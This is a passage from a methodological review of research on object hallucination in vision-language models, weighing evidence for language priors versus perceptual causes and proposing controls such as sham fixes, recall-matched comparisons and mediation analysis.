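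The evidence against VCD's correction mostly counts against the assumption that the noise isolates the prior, since subtracting the noisy pass also pushed LLaVA-1.5's answers towards "yes". Similar evidence doesn't show that language priors were the wrong explanation, although Yin and colleagues concluded that it did. Researchers can study the cause of hallucinations without a fix, by looking inside the model or by changing the question, the picture or the encoder.

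### Does the encoder see what the model gets wrong?

LLaVA-1.5's image encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Ren and colleagues took the questions that LLaVA-1.5 got wrong in POPE's random MSCOCO setting and tested whether CLIP could answer them without the language model. They put each object's name into a phrase such as "A photo of a dog" and measured how closely CLIP's vector for the phrase matched its vector for the image. CLIP was right 83% of the time. They concluded that the encoder can detect these objects and that hallucinations come mainly from the language model.

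However, their sample of "hallucinations" seems to include every wrong answer, including misses. Taking "yes" as the positive answer, their precision of 83.7% and recall of 98.3% imply this breakdown for every 100 questions:

| LLaVA-1.5's error | Questions | CLIP correct |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a present object | 82 | 80 |
| Hallucinated an absent object | 18 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 83 |

The split is plausible because LLaVA-1.5's ordinary scores in the same setting imply about 408 misses and 93 hallucinations, or 81% misses. CLIP detected nearly all the objects LLaVA-1.5 had missed, but it also "detected" the absent object in about 85% of the real hallucinations, and answering yes every time would have scored 82%.

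The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that information about present objects is lost after the encoder. For hallucinations, it suggests the opposite of what Ren and colleagues concluded, since the encoder usually made the same mistake as the full model. But this is only weak evidence that perception is at fault. CLIP's answers depend on how close a match counts as a yes, and with this cut-off about 96% of them were yes. A stricter cut-off might have rejected more of the absent objects. CLIP also compares the phrase with a single vector for the whole image, while LLaVA-1.5 receives a separate vector for each patch.

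### Answers with and without the image

In a second experiment, Ren and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5's output with what its language model produces from the text alone. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. It averaged 1.20 when the model was right and 0.46 when it was wrong, which they took as a sign that language priors have more influence when the model hallucinates. In one example, the picture shows Snow White with six dwarfs, but LLaVA-1.5-13B answers seven with or without the picture.

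The difference in averages is a correlation, and uncertainty alone could produce it. Suppose the text-only output is split evenly between "yes" and "no", so the prior favors neither. A correct answer with 95% confidence would have a divergence of 0.49, and a wrong answer with 65% confidence would have one of 0.05. Models are often less confident when they are wrong, so their wrong answers tend to be closer to an even split, whatever caused the error. The wrong answers here are also mostly misses.

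An appendix to the paper defines hallucination as a response that is almost independent of the image. In symbols, hallucination is stronger when this quantity is smaller:

I(y; v | x) = E_v [ D_KL(p_m ‖ p_u) ]

Here y is the response, v is the image and x is the question, while p_m and p_u are the output probabilities with and without the image. This definition makes the language-prior explanation true by default. It counts a correct guess that a banana is yellow as a hallucination if the model made it without using the image, but doesn't count mistaking a dog for a cat, because that answer came from the image. The equation also requires p_u to be the model's average output over all possible images, which a text-only run doesn't measure.

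Ren and colleagues cite LLaVA-1.5-7B's text-only accuracy of 47.6% as further support for their hypothesis, but any method that ignores the image should score about 50% on a balanced test. The model's separate rates of yes answers for present and absent objects are more informative. Without the image, it said yes to 45% of the present objects and 50% of the absent ones (the second figure is calculated from the precision). Present objects are more common on average than randomly chosen absent ones, so a model that expected common objects should have said yes to the present ones more often. Its text-only answers to these questions show no sign of such an expectation.

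*Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* questions whether a model's output is the right place to look for a language prior. It compares the model's internal state at the last token with and without the image, at each layer. In the early layers, the image changes this state by about the same amount for every question. From a certain layer onward, it changes the state more on questions where the model needs the image to reach its answer. This transition happens at around layers 18 to 20 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the researchers found a similar one in all ten models they tested.

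They then average the distance between the two states from that layer, l*, to the last layer, L:

TVI = [1 / (L − l* + 1)] · Σ d(z_with image, z_without image)

TVI stands for total visual integration, and a low value is supposed to indicate a strong language prior. To compare it with other measures, they calculated how well each one tracked correct answers on two benchmarks, VLind-Bench and ViLP, which test whether models can overcome their expectations. On VLind-Bench, TVI had a rank correlation of 0.72 with correctness for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These are the correlations for the two usual alternatives:

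| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VLind-Bench | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ViLP | InternVL3-8B, VLind-Bench | InternVL3-8B, ViLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the image | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Difference between outputs | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.56 |

Attention performs badly in three of the four cases, perhaps because a model can attend strongly to the wrong part of an image. This is a problem for theories that blame hallucination on low attention to the image. The difference between outputs, which Ren and colleagues used, performs better but inconsistently. On ViLP with InternVL3-8B, it did almost as well as TVI, which scored 0.57.

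TVI measures how much the image changed the model's internal state, so a badly misread image could give a high value. The researchers also found the transition layer by sorting questions according to whether the image changed the answer, which makes some difference in the later layers almost inevitable. Their one intervention used PAI, a hallucination fix that increases attention to the image. It raised TVI from 0.038 to 0.144, but accuracy only from 50.0% to 52.3%. More attention to the image would be expected to change the model's internal state, so this result does little to show that TVI measures a prior. The evidence is still correlational, and it comes from questions designed to exploit expectations, not from ordinary object hallucinations.

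### Information that is present but unused

Li, Zhou and colleagues, who developed the Obliviate method, looked for the point where LLaVA-1.5-7B loses information about whether an object is present. They trained and validated linear probes to detect dogs, using 7,000 ordinary MSCOCO photographs, half of them with dogs. They then tested the probes on 177 other images in which a black rectangle covered the dog.

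Probes on the image encoder's output correctly classified 100% of the test images as containing no dog. The accuracy of probes on the visual tokens fell gradually through the language model to 94.92%. The model's own answers were correct 80.79% of the time. Li, Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to the output layer, which they argue fails to turn accurate visual information into words.

In a test of this size, 94.92% is 168 images and 80.79% is 143, so the argument rests on a difference of 25 images and one kind of object. The right answer was also "no" for every masked image, so the test couldn't have exposed a probe that reported no dog whenever an image contained a black rectangle.

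A more basic problem with blaming the output layer is that it reads only the state of the final token, while the 94.92% comes from an average over the visual tokens. If the information never got from the visual tokens to the final one, the fault would lie in the layers that should have moved it. Probes on the text tokens were even more accurate, so much of the information did reach the text, but those probes also averaged over several tokens. The fair comparison would be a probe on the final token alone.

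Even a perfect probe would rule out only the possibility that the encoder lost the information. It would not show that a language prior caused the errors. Researchers train a probe on the right labels for one task, so it can pick up faint information that the rest of the network never uses. It can also rely on clues such as a leash or a park. Bendre and colleagues' probes, which did well on a much wider range of objects, have the same limitation. If the information is there and the model still answers "yes", something else must have caused that answer. It could be a prior, a general bias towards "yes", or another part of the picture that looks like the object.

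To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change its internal values and see whether the answer changes. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this with activation patching, which copies values from one run of a model into another. On POPE's adversarial questions, it finds that five quite different models are organized similarly, with two pathways involved in hallucination. Unlike a probe, activation patching can identify parts of the network that affect the answer. But such a part could be carrying a learned expectation or a misread shape, and knowing where it is doesn't show which.

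### Changing the question

HalluScope has the clearest evidence for any kind of language prior. The false-premise effect described earlier comes from an intervention in which Khayatan and colleagues changed only the question and kept the image and the object the same. But the size of the effect is uncertain. The model can simply answer no to "Is there a baseball cap?", while "What logo appears on the baseball cap?" requires it to contradict the user without being asked, so some of the drop may reflect a tendency to avoid contradicting users.

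The benchmark's evidence about co-occurrence is weaker because it compares different objects. To choose a plausible absent object, the researchers scored how much more often each candidate appeared with the objects in the picture than chance would predict. They took the highest-scoring candidate that their checks found to be absent. An object-detection model did most of the checking, and a vision-language model resolved the uncertain cases. If these checks missed an object that was in the picture, a model that correctly answered yes would be marked wrong. This error is more likely with a plausible object than with a random one.

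Molmo-7B-D is an exception to Khayatan and colleagues' conclusion that the models perceive images well enough. They report accuracy above 85% for all models on present objects and unrelated absent ones, but in the half of the benchmark that uses a wider range of objects, Molmo-7B-D correctly denied only 76.5% of the unrelated absent objects. Co-occurrence can't easily explain why it wrongly reported almost a quarter of them.

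### Changing the picture

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-HalBench*, test the effect of co-occurrence by changing the image. They use an image-editing model to replace one object with another that rarely appears in that setting. For example, a bear might replace the person in a skiing photograph. They then ask the model being tested about objects that often accompany the original object but appear in neither version. If the person's presence made the model more likely to report a backpack, it should report one less often after the person is replaced.

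The benchmark has 757 original photographs and 1,387 edited ones, with 2,774 questions about absent objects for each group. It also asks about a real object that is in both versions, such as the skis. The table shows how often each model said yes:

| | Absent object: original | Absent object: edited | False yes answers removed | Real object: original | Real object: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
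| Kimi-VL-A3B | 24.8% | 14.6% | 41% | 91.0% | 85.6% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 27.6% | 20.5% | 26% | 88.9% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.4% | 1.9% | 21% | 70.0% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o | 9.0% | 7.5% | 17% | 79.1% | 75.5% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 21.9% | 19.1% | 13% | 89.8% | 86.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 18.9% | 17.8% | 6% | 90.9% | 86.4% |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 6.3% | 6.0% | 5% | 81.8% | 77.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 5.2% | 5.0% | 4% | 82.8% | 79.2% |
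| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.6% | 12.3% | 2% | 81.9% | 73.8% |

False yes answers fell for all nine models, but the median reduction was only 13%. In seven of the nine, the edit changed reports of the real object by more percentage points than reports of the absent ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro's reports of real objects fell by 8.1 points, while its reports of absent ones fell by only 0.3. Associations between objects seem to help these models find real objects at least as much as they lead them to report absent ones.

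This is the effect of an intervention, although an imperfect one. Replacing a person leaves the snow and the ski lift in place, and these may also suggest a backpack, so the test could understate the effect of the whole scene. It could also overstate that effect, because the edit removes anything about the person that looked like a backpack. Unnatural editing may explain some of the misses. Xu and colleagues removed poor images by hand and checked the rest with CLIP. The edited region's average match with the original object fell from 26.5 to 22.4, while its match with the replacement rose from 20.6 to 27.5.

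They suggest that newer models may be more prone to false associations, based partly on Qwen2.5-VL-7B missing 27.3% of the out-of-place objects. But that model also missed 30% of the ordinary real objects in the original photographs, so it may just tend to answer no. InternVL2.5-8B is a better example because it missed 29.3% of the out-of-place objects but only 11.1% of the ordinary ones.

The experiment also can't show where in the model the association is stored. Image encoders combine information from across the picture, and they learn from photographs in which people and backpacks often appear together. An encoder could therefore pass a faint "backpack" signal to the language model. The results support a language prior if the term covers any learned expectation about objects, but they don't show whether the error came from a pattern the language model learned from text or from the encoder.

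In the masked-image test that Li, Zhou and colleagues used for Obliviate, LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered yes for about half of the covered objects, so it could give those answers without seeing the object. However, a rectangle covering up to a quarter of the picture suggests that something is behind it, and guessing the object from the scene isn't unreasonable.

The covered images came from LLaVA-1.5's own training data, and the model got a higher F1 on a similar test made from images it hadn't trained on. There is no obvious reason why it would perceive familiar images less accurately. It may have memorized what the images showed before they were covered. That would also be a kind of prior, but one tied to particular images, and it would matter much less for a new photograph.

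### Evidence for perceptual causes

The most direct test of perception is to change the image encoder. *Beyond Language Priors* did this with LLaVA-1.5-7B. POPE accuracy was 82.2% with a weaker version of CLIP and 86.4% with SigLIP, a stronger encoder, which means the model made about a quarter fewer errors with SigLIP. Degrading the visual features in other ways also lowered accuracy.

This intervention on the visual side is good evidence that poor perception causes errors on POPE. But accuracy doesn't show whether those errors were hallucinations or misses, and the result doesn't exclude a role for language priors. In the earlier example of the fork in a blurry picture, either sharper vision or a weaker prior would have prevented the mistake.

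The choice of encoder also affects which mistakes a model makes. *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces a benchmark with ten categories of hallucination and finds that the encoder significantly affects the results. It describes CLIP as good at matching images with text but worse than vision-only encoders such as DINOv2 at capturing fine detail. If hallucinations depended only on language priors, the encoder should make little difference.

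In *Watch Closely*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2025) give a small demonstration that vision and language both affect a model's score for an object. They made three images in which a person stayed the same size while a car got smaller. The model's score for "car" fell almost in proportion to the car's area, while its score for "person" hardly changed. When they replaced the opening words "In this picture," with "On the road," the score for "car" rose sharply. It also rose with a blank image, so the words alone were enough to raise it. Three images are too few to measure the effect, so this is only an illustration. The images also did contain a car, so a low score would have led the model to miss a real object rather than hallucinate one.

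The masked-image test also includes models with different encoders, resolutions and sizes. Li, Zhou and colleagues conclude from it that better vision helps more than a larger language model. These are some of their results, with the discrimination measure d′ calculated from the two rates:

| | Present objects reported | Covered objects reported | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.4% | 51.0% | 1.7 |
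| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 94.4% | 49.0% | 1.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 92.8% | 33.8% | 1.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 94.4% | 34.2% | 2.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 88.4% | 5.8% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96.2% | 22.2% | 2.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 94.6% | 35.8% | 2.0 |

LLaVA-NeXT can process images at higher resolution than LLaVA-1.5 and reported far fewer covered objects. That fits their conclusion, although the two models also differ in other ways. The Qwen2-VL results are harder to explain by vision. All three sizes can adjust their resolution to the image, yet the largest reported six times as many covered objects as the smallest. A larger language model may have stronger priors about what belongs in a scene, or it may have memorized its training images better. The comparison therefore gives some evidence for each side.

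### How much each cause could explain

HalluScope gives a rough upper estimate of the share of errors caused by co-occurrence. With MSCOCO objects, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly reported 45.4% of the plausible absent objects and 8.9% of the unrelated ones. If it would make errors at the 8.9% rate without any association, then association accounts for 80% of its errors on plausible objects. The same calculation gives 63% to 85% across the five models, and 42% to 71% in the half of HalluScope with a wider range of objects. These estimates are probably too high, because plausible objects are also more likely to resemble something in the picture or to be mislabeled as absent.

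The reductions of 2% to 41% in *Causal-HalBench* are probably too low, because it removed only one of the things that might suggest the absent object. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the only model in both tests, *HalluScope* puts the share at 71% to 85%. *Causal-HalBench* puts it at 21%, but that figure is based on a difference of about 14 questions. The true share could be almost anywhere between these figures, and it applies only to objects that fit the scene, which are the ones that co-occurrence is most likely to affect.

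False premises have a large effect on how models answer the questions that contain them. If a model that wrongly reports an object when asked directly would also accept a premise that the object is there, then the premise accounts for another 40% to 68% of the failures on HalluScope's MSCOCO objects, depending on the model. But POPE's questions and simple caption requests don't presuppose that the object is there, so this kind of prior, though well supported, can't explain the scores on the benchmarks that most of the fixes were meant to improve.

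A general lean towards "yes" can add to hallucinations only in models that have one. With greedy decoding, LLaVA-1.5-7B leans towards "no" on the MSCOCO questions, so a lean towards "yes" can't cause its hallucinations there. It could contribute on GQA's adversarial questions, where the model answers "yes" too often. Tests without an image provide good evidence that learned facts, such as the usual color of a banana, influence answers, but they mostly affect colors, numbers and other details. There is little evidence that they make a model report an object that isn't there.

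Perception must account for a substantial share of LLaVA-1.5's POPE errors, given the effect of changing its encoder, but perception's share of the hallucinations alone is unknown. The shares for perception and language priors don't have to add up to 100%, because many errors may need both an unclear image and a misleading expectation.

Most of these estimates come from open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. *Causal-HalBench* tested two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now several generations old. Their reductions differed widely, at 17% and 2%. An estimate for one model is therefore a poor guide to another, including the much stronger models now in use.

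## What a convincing validation would require

A successful treatment helped to show what causes ulcers because researchers also checked the steps between the treatment and the result. Papers on hallucination often omit this check. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) describes a method that removes the strongest components of what the paper takes to be linguistic bias from a model's internal values. POPE scores rose by about one point on two models, and other hallucination scores also improved. Recall held steady on one model and fell from 77.9% to 75.1% on the other. From these results, the paper concludes that the method matches or beats slower ones, "proving that linguistic bias is a universal artifact of forced modality alignment". Better scores on two models can't prove that claim. To support it, researchers would have to show that the fix reduces hallucination and that it does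 so by weakening the prior.

### Showing that the fix works

Each of these tests removes a different explanation for a better score:

| Test | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| Use greedy decoding with and without the fix | Token choices became less random |
| Apply the plausibility constraint alone | The constraint removed improbable tokens |
| Add the same number to z_yes − z_no on every question | The model became readier to say yes or no |
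| Make a random change of the same size | Any disturbance would have had this effect |
| Report hit and false-alarm rates | The model missed fewer objects but hallucinated as much |
| Compare captions at equal recall, and report their length | The captions mentioned fewer objects |
| Count the right answers that the fix spoils | The fix changed many answers almost at random |

Yin and colleagues proposed three of these requirements in 2025. They asked researchers to check whether a fix changes the decoding strategy and whether it pushes answers in only one direction, and to report how many correct answers it makes incorrect.

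Using different decoding methods for the baseline and the fix can also make the fix look worse than it is. Khayatan and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding but switched to sampling when they added VCD, as VCD's designers had done. POPE accuracy fell from 87.6% to 84.6%, but some of that drop probably came from the sampling.

The rule against one-way changes is too strict, because a fix that removed only hallucinations would change answers only from yes to no, which is what its designers would want. A fairer test is whether the fix beats a uniform shift of the same average size, like the constants that Bendre and colleagues added to every POPE question.

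Counting spoiled answers helps to show whether a gain is real. Suppose two fixes each gain 20 correct answers. One corrects 20 errors and spoils nothing, while the other corrects 100 and spoils 80. Accuracy is the same, but McNemar's test, a standard test for paired answers, separates them:

z = (corrected − spoiled) / √(corrected + spoiled)

This gives 4.5 for the fix that spoils nothing and 1.5 for the other. A value below about 2 could easily be chance.

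Some of the most thorough controls are in *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, where Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the diagnosis of pneumonia from 624 chest X-rays by adding a vector to the models' internal values. The models answered yes or no, so a push towards yes could look like better diagnosis. With the usual cut-off for a yes, a vector built from statements about pneumonia raised one model's F1 from 0.58 to 0.87, but a sham vector built only from yes-style and no-style prompts did just as well. The researchers then used separate images to choose the best cut-off for each version. The unmodified model scored 0.891 and the one with the pneumonia vector 0.885, so the whole gain had come from the cut-off.

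The improvement held up in this test for one of the three models, NV-Reason, where a vector built from X-rays raised F1 from 0.769 to 0.873. Answering yes every time would also score 0.769, because 390 of the 624 images show pneumonia. With the vector, the model detected 97% of the pneumonia cases and correctly answered no for 59% of the healthy patients, a result that a push towards answering yes could not have produced.

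Farina and colleagues also tried 20 random vectors of the same size in each condition. For one model, the random vectors did about as well as the chosen ones before the cut-offs were adjusted. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that strong random vectors can turn "yes" into "no", which would remove hallucinations as well as hits. The researchers therefore tested their own vectors only at strengths too low for random ones to do this. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, also recommends random changes of equal size, paraphrases, and matched statements with the labels reversed.

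Validation on captions needs a control for recall, even if it already controls for length. Lee compared four trained versions of LLaVA-1.5, including RLAIF-V, with the original model stopped early. At equal recall, early stopping reproduced between 58% and 86% of the improvement in the object-level CHAIR score for three of the four. At equal length, it reproduced no more than 24%, because the trained models named fewer kinds of object without writing much less. The fourth version, HA-DPO, had no measurable advantage at equal recall.

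Lee's results also show how uncertain small gains are. On the first 500 images, a version called CSR kept a 1.3-point advantage at equal recall, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 2.75. Many decoding papers report differences this size from the same number of captions without giving a confidence interval.

*Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) passes one of the tests in the table. It retrains only the attention heads it links to hallucination and adds a control on decoding. Both CHAIR scores fell significantly on 400 images, and a comparison with random heads from the same layers supported the choice of heads. But the captions also became shorter and more conservative, so part of the gain might disappear if recall were held equal.

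### Showing that the prior was the cause

A fix could pass all of those tests by improving the model's use of the image. Further tests are needed to show that it worked by weakening a language prior:

| Test | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| Measure reliance on the prior with and without the fix | The fix left the prior unchanged |
| Estimate how much of the gain came from that change | The prior weakened, but something else produced the gain |
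| Compare images that contradict the prior with images that agree with it | The model improved in general |
| Strengthen the prior | The prior accompanies hallucinations without causing them |
| Vary the strength of the fix | One setting happened to work |
| Compare the fix with one aimed at perception | Any effective fix would produce the same pattern |

Researchers should measure reliance on the prior with different questions from those used for the benchmark score. Fang and colleagues measure the prior itself with the score based on text-only answers. Across 2,839 sentences, all five models tested made more mistakes when this score was higher. To separate perception from the choice of answer, they also asked simple questions about each picture. When Gemma 3 4B kept its wrong text-only answer, it still recognized the correct activity or object 93% of the time, but it rejected misleading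 descriptions, such as women playing volleyball when they were playing soccer, only 16% of the time. The model seems to see correctly and then follow its prior, but a general lean towards yes could explain some of the contrast, because the right answer was always yes to the recognition questions and no to the misleading ones.

The edited photographs from Xu and colleagues provide a more direct measure, because the drop in false yes answers after an edit shows how much a model depends on the association. A fix that weakens the association should shrink this drop more than a uniform push towards "no" would.

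Yu and colleagues measured something closer to the mechanism that their fix, Fox, is supposed to act on. In 1,000 hallucinated and 1,000 faithful samples from LLaVA-1.5, attention to the system prompt distinguished the two groups with a score of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. This score is probably too high, because they used the same samples to weight the attention heads. Attention to a sentence like "You are a helpful assistant" is also a very indirect measure of an expectation about chairs. Fox reduced this attention in four heads they show, but the reduction may not have caused Fox's better scores.

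### Mediation analysis

Mediation analysis estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through a particular intermediate step. Here, the treatment is the fix, the step is reliance on the prior, and the outcome is hallucination. In the simplest version,

total effect = a × b + c′

where a is how much the fix changes reliance, b is how much hallucination changes for each unit of reliance, and c′ is the effect by all other routes.

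Suppose a fix cuts a model's hallucination rate from 30% to 20% and lowers its score for reliance on language priors by 0.2. If each 0.1 drop in that score lowers the hallucination rate by 3 percentage points, reduced reliance accounts for 6 of the 10 points. The other 4 came from something else, perhaps a greater tendency to answer "no".

The calculation depends on strong assumptions. The reliance score must be accurate, reliance must have the same effect on hallucination with and without the fix, and no hidden factor can affect both reliance and hallucination. Blurry pictures, for example, may make a model rely more on its prior and also misread shapes. Comparing blurry pictures with clear ones would then make b too large, because b would include errors of perception that the prior didn't cause. Assigning the fix at random doesn't solve this, because the researchers still haven't controlled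 how much the model relies on its prior.

Researchers can run a neural network again on the same input and change one step, which they can't do with a patient. They could apply a fix but restore the original values in the parts of the network that carry the prior. If the improvement disappeared, it must have depended on those parts. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a similar method to study how models locate and classify objects, and calculates a "mediation fraction" for every attention head. Only a few heads had large fractions. The main region was in the early to middle layers of LLaVA and the middle to late layers of InternVL, so researchers would have to find the relevant parts of each model separately.

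*Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2025) describes one of its experiments as a mediator analysis. Increasing attention to the image reduced hallucination, which is evidence that attention affects hallucination. But the experiment measures the total effect of changing attention, not how much of a language prior's influence passes through attention or how much of the fix's gain comes from weakening that influence.

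### Where a fix should help, and where it should not

If a fix weakens a particular prior, it should help most when that prior is wrong. It should do little for plain errors of perception, and it may even do harm when the prior is right. Khayatan and colleagues provide results of this kind for false premises. They trained LLaVA-1.5 in two ways to reject questions about the details of absent objects. One used the data mix from an earlier method, Antidote, and the other was their own method, HalluVL-DPO. The last column comes from CP-Bench, a separate benchmark, and the figures are percentages of correct responses:

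| | Present object | Plausible absent object | False premise | True premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.9 | 58.5 | 5.9 | 100 |
| Antidote | 94.9 | 53.9 | 81.8 | 70.5 |
| HalluVL-DPO | 87.4 | 76.5 | 83.5 | 75.5 |

With Antidote, the model rejected far more false premises but became no better at identifying the objects in the picture. The effect of a misleading question therefore seems largely separate from both perception and co-occurrence. Some of the gain came from the model contradicting the user more readily, since accuracy on true premises fell by almost 30 points. But this can't explain all of the gain, because accuracy on false premises rose from 0.5% to 78.5% on CP-Bench.

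On plausible absent objects, HalluVL-DPO's apparent gain is almost entirely a shift towards answering "no". The rates for present and plausible absent objects give a d′ of 1.84 before training and 1.87 after it. Accuracy on POPE hardly changed with either method. It was 87.6% for the original model, 88.1% with Antidote and 86.6% with HalluVL-DPO. POPE's questions contain no false premises, so its accuracy scores didn't reflect a large improvement against one kind of language prior.

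Strengthening a prior should increase hallucination. Khayatan and colleagues do this by putting false premises in the question, and researchers could also train a model on extra text in which tables always come with chairs. That training should make the model hallucinate more chairs but not more surfboards. Without checking that the increase is specific, researchers couldn't rule out that the change had just disturbed the model, which may be what happened when both encouraging and discouraging prefixes made InstructBLIP hallucinate more.

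Varying the dose is a weaker test on its own, because a sham intervention can also have a larger effect at higher doses. For example, a stronger push towards "no" will steadily reduce hallucinations. Yu and colleagues found that captions contained fewer hallucinations as Fox disrupted more heads, while F1 barely changed, which is encouraging. It would be better evidence for their theory if hallucinations also fell as the measured reliance on the prior fell. Tripling the strength of contrastive decoding helped some methods and hurt others, so a higher dose is not always better.

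Comparing a fix with a rival is useful when the theories behind them predict different results. *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) argues that hallucinated objects usually resemble something in the picture. For example, a model reported a television while attending to a microwave with a similar glass panel. The paper used noise to hide most of the image, and attributes 80% of the changes in hallucination to visual resemblance and only 8.6% to language priors. But noise also hides the scene that makes an object seem likely, so some of that 80% could be due to co-occurrence. To separate the two, researchers could test both kinds of fix on images of microwaves that look like televisions and of living rooms that have no television. A fix for priors should prevent more hallucinated televisions in the living rooms, and a fix for perception should prevent more in the microwave images.

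### A worked design

One experiment could combine several of these tests by asking yes/no questions about objects that the language prior makes likely or unlikely in a scene, with some of each kind present and some absent. In a kitchen, the prior agrees with the image when a refrigerator is present or a surfboard is absent, and conflicts with it when a refrigerator is absent or a surfboard is present. HalluScope and *Causal-HalBench* already contain many suitable questions.

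The model answers every question with greedy decoding, first unmodified, then with the fix, and then with a sham fix that adds a constant bias towards "yes". The researchers use separate questions to choose a constant that raises overall accuracy as much as the fix does, so comparing overall accuracy won't distinguish the two.

The invented results below come from the earlier sum of evidence and prior, with some random variation added. The evidence averages +1.2 for present objects and −1.2 for absent ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The prior adds 0.5 for expected objects and subtracts 0.5 for unexpected ones. The model also leans towards "no", which subtracts 0.5 from every total, and it answers yes when the total is above zero. The sham removes the lean. A fix that works as intended cuts the prior from 0.5 to 0.1, while a fix that improves perception raises the average evidence from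 1.2 to 1.32. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| | Agree: expected, present | Agree: unexpected, absent | Conflict: unexpected, present | Conflict: expected, absent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 88.5 | 98.6 | 57.9 | 88.5 | 83.4 |
| Sham | 95.5 | 95.5 | 75.8 | 75.8 | 85.7 |
| Fix, if it weakens the prior | 78.8 | 96.4 | 72.6 | 94.5 | 85.6 |
| Fix, if it improves perception | 90.7 | 99.0 | 62.6 | 90.7 | 85.7 |

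Overall accuracy is almost identical in the last three rows, but the patterns are very different. With the sham, the model finds more real objects of both kinds and hallucinates more of both. Better perception improves every result a little. Only a weaker prior reduces hallucinations of expected objects while making the model miss more of the expected objects that are there. If a paper reports that nothing got worse, its fix probably didn't weaken a prior that was sometimes right.

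A single number summarizes the pattern:

contrast = change in accuracy on conflicting images − change on agreeing images

It is about 16 points if the fix weakens the prior, 2 if it improves perception and less than 1 for the sham. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ between the fix and the sham at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need roughly

n = 7.85 × (D₁ + D₂) / Δ²

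questions of each type, conflicting and agreeing. D₁ and D₂ are the shares of questions in the two groups that only one of the two methods gets right. If both are 20%, about 130 questions of each type would be enough.

Real fixes are likely to have smaller effects. If the fix cut the prior only from 0.5 to 0.4, overall accuracy would rise by 0.8 points and the contrast would be about 4 points. With D₁ and D₂ at 10%, the researchers would need about 1,000 questions of each type to distinguish the fix from a sham, and about 1,400 to distinguish it from better perception. One setting of POPE has a similar number of questions, but here each question should use a different image because answers about the same image are not independent. With 2,000 questions and a tenth of the answers changing, the 0.8-point gain in overall accuracy would barely exceed its standard error of 0.7. The contrast would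 therefore be easier to detect than the overall gain, and also more informative about the cause.

### Two objections

An engineer may only need a fix to work. Batch normalization is very useful even though its original explanation was probably wrong, and a company that wants fewer false objects in its captions may not care why a method removes them. This is a good reason to skip the tests of the cause, as long as the paper makes no claim about it. Fazli and colleagues take this approach, describing the pattern in the scores and stating that it isn't a claim about why each method behaves as it does.

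The engineer still needs to test whether the fix works, because a benchmark gain may not carry over to other tasks. In Fazli and colleagues' results, only two of the 18 combinations of model and method improved fine-grained perception by more than one point. One method, AGLA, raised LLaVA-1.5's mathematics score by 6.4 points but lowered its science and technology score by 10.4. An explanation of why a fix works also helps to predict where it will fail. Someone who knows that a method mainly adds yes answers will expect it to help a model that misses many objects and harm one that already answers yes too often.

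A more fundamental objection is that no intervention on a neural network isolates one cause, because the same parts of a network do many jobs and several parts may do the same job. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (2026) cites research showing that attention heads are often redundant, and calls removing them indiscriminately a blunt instrument. Huang warns that a deliberately weakened pass may lose ordinary language ability along with the unwanted bias. Xu and colleagues, who edit the picture instead, acknowledge that their edits only approximate the ideal intervention.

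Hallucination fixes can have side effects, but so can drugs, and medical researchers can still learn about causes by giving both groups the same side effects or by using treatments whose side effects differ. Similarly, a sham fix can reproduce a push towards answering "yes", and altering random attention heads can reproduce general damage to the network. If changing the question, editing the picture and altering the network all point to the same prior, each result would need a different accidental explanation if that prior were not the cause.

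Some interventions are fairly precise. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* reports that suppressing one pathway reduced object hallucination by up to 76%, while accuracy fell by no more than two points. Researchers would still need to compare images that agree with the suspected prior and images that conflict with it to show whether the pathway carries that prior.

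The objection is strongest if evidence and prior mix so thoroughly that no part of the network represents either one alone. Researchers could then not subtract the prior from inside the model, and any method said to do so would need a different explanation. They could still vary the question or the scene to measure how much an expectation changes the model's answers, because that doesn't require the prior to be represented separately.
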